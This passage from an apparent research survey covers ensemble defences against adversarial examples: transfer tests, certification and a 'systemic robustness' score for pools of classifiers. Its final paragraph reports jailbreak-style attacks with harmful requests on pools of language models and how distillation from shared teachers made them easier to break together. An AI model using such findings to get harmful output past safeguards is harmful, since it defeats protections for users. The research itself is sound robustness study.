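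In later, tougher tests, Yang and colleagues increased the number of attack steps. TRS kept its robustness, while the groups from Pang's method and GAL lost much of theirs. They also tried examples made for ordinary groups, with 18 attempts per image, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. With changes of size 0.06 on CIFAR-10, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other group fell below 6%. But attackers who knew the TRS networks cut accuracy to 15.1% with changes a third of that size. An elastic-net attack, which penalises large changes instead of capping them, reduced the MNIST group's accuracy to 1.4% at the attack's strongest setting.

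Adversarial training of a single network is still a strong defense. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy at 8/255, while the TRS group kept 15.1% at about 5/255. The gap is large even though the single network faced larger perturbations, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The methods can be combined, and Yang and colleagues report that adding adversarial training made their groups more robust.

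### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences still rely on transfer tests. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several image filters so that their gradients diverge, and reports that PGD examples made through one filter rarely work through another. The attacks used 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual size. DVERGE passed a similar test before ARC broke it, so this result is weak evidence that the filters would withstand an attack on all of them at once.

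Certification is a better answer to the objection, because it proves that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction. The proof covers any attack within that size, including joint attacks and ones that nobody has invented yet. *CEAR* (2026) combines certification with training that makes the group's members more diverse, and reports certifying against larger perturbations than earlier groups did. Combining the members' outputs with a geometric median certified more images at small perturbation sizes, while fixed weights worked better at larger sizes.

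In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to make every network in a pool, or a chosen share of them, fail on at least one. They divide this count by the number of networks to get a score. If two altered versions of an image are enough to break a pool of ten, the score is 0.2. A low score means the networks share weaknesses, even if no single input fools them all.

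One comparison used three pools of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in initial weights, those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third pool scored substantially higher than the other two at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and stayed ahead as the limit rose. This fits the advice in *TREND* to seek diversity from more than the random seed.

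Training networks on a shared source can reduce that diversity. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks from the most varied pool and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" network. Attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before, but the attacker needed fewer different inputs to break 85% of the pool. They saw the same trend in language models attacked with harmful requests. Breaking all eight models in a pool took an average of 5.4 inputs at first, 4.1 after the models had trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The search for these inputs is approximate, so the true numbers may be lower. Some of the decline may also have occurred because the individual models became less robust. In a separate pool of ten small models, the score fell by 15.0% while the models' individual robustness fell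 by 5.3%.
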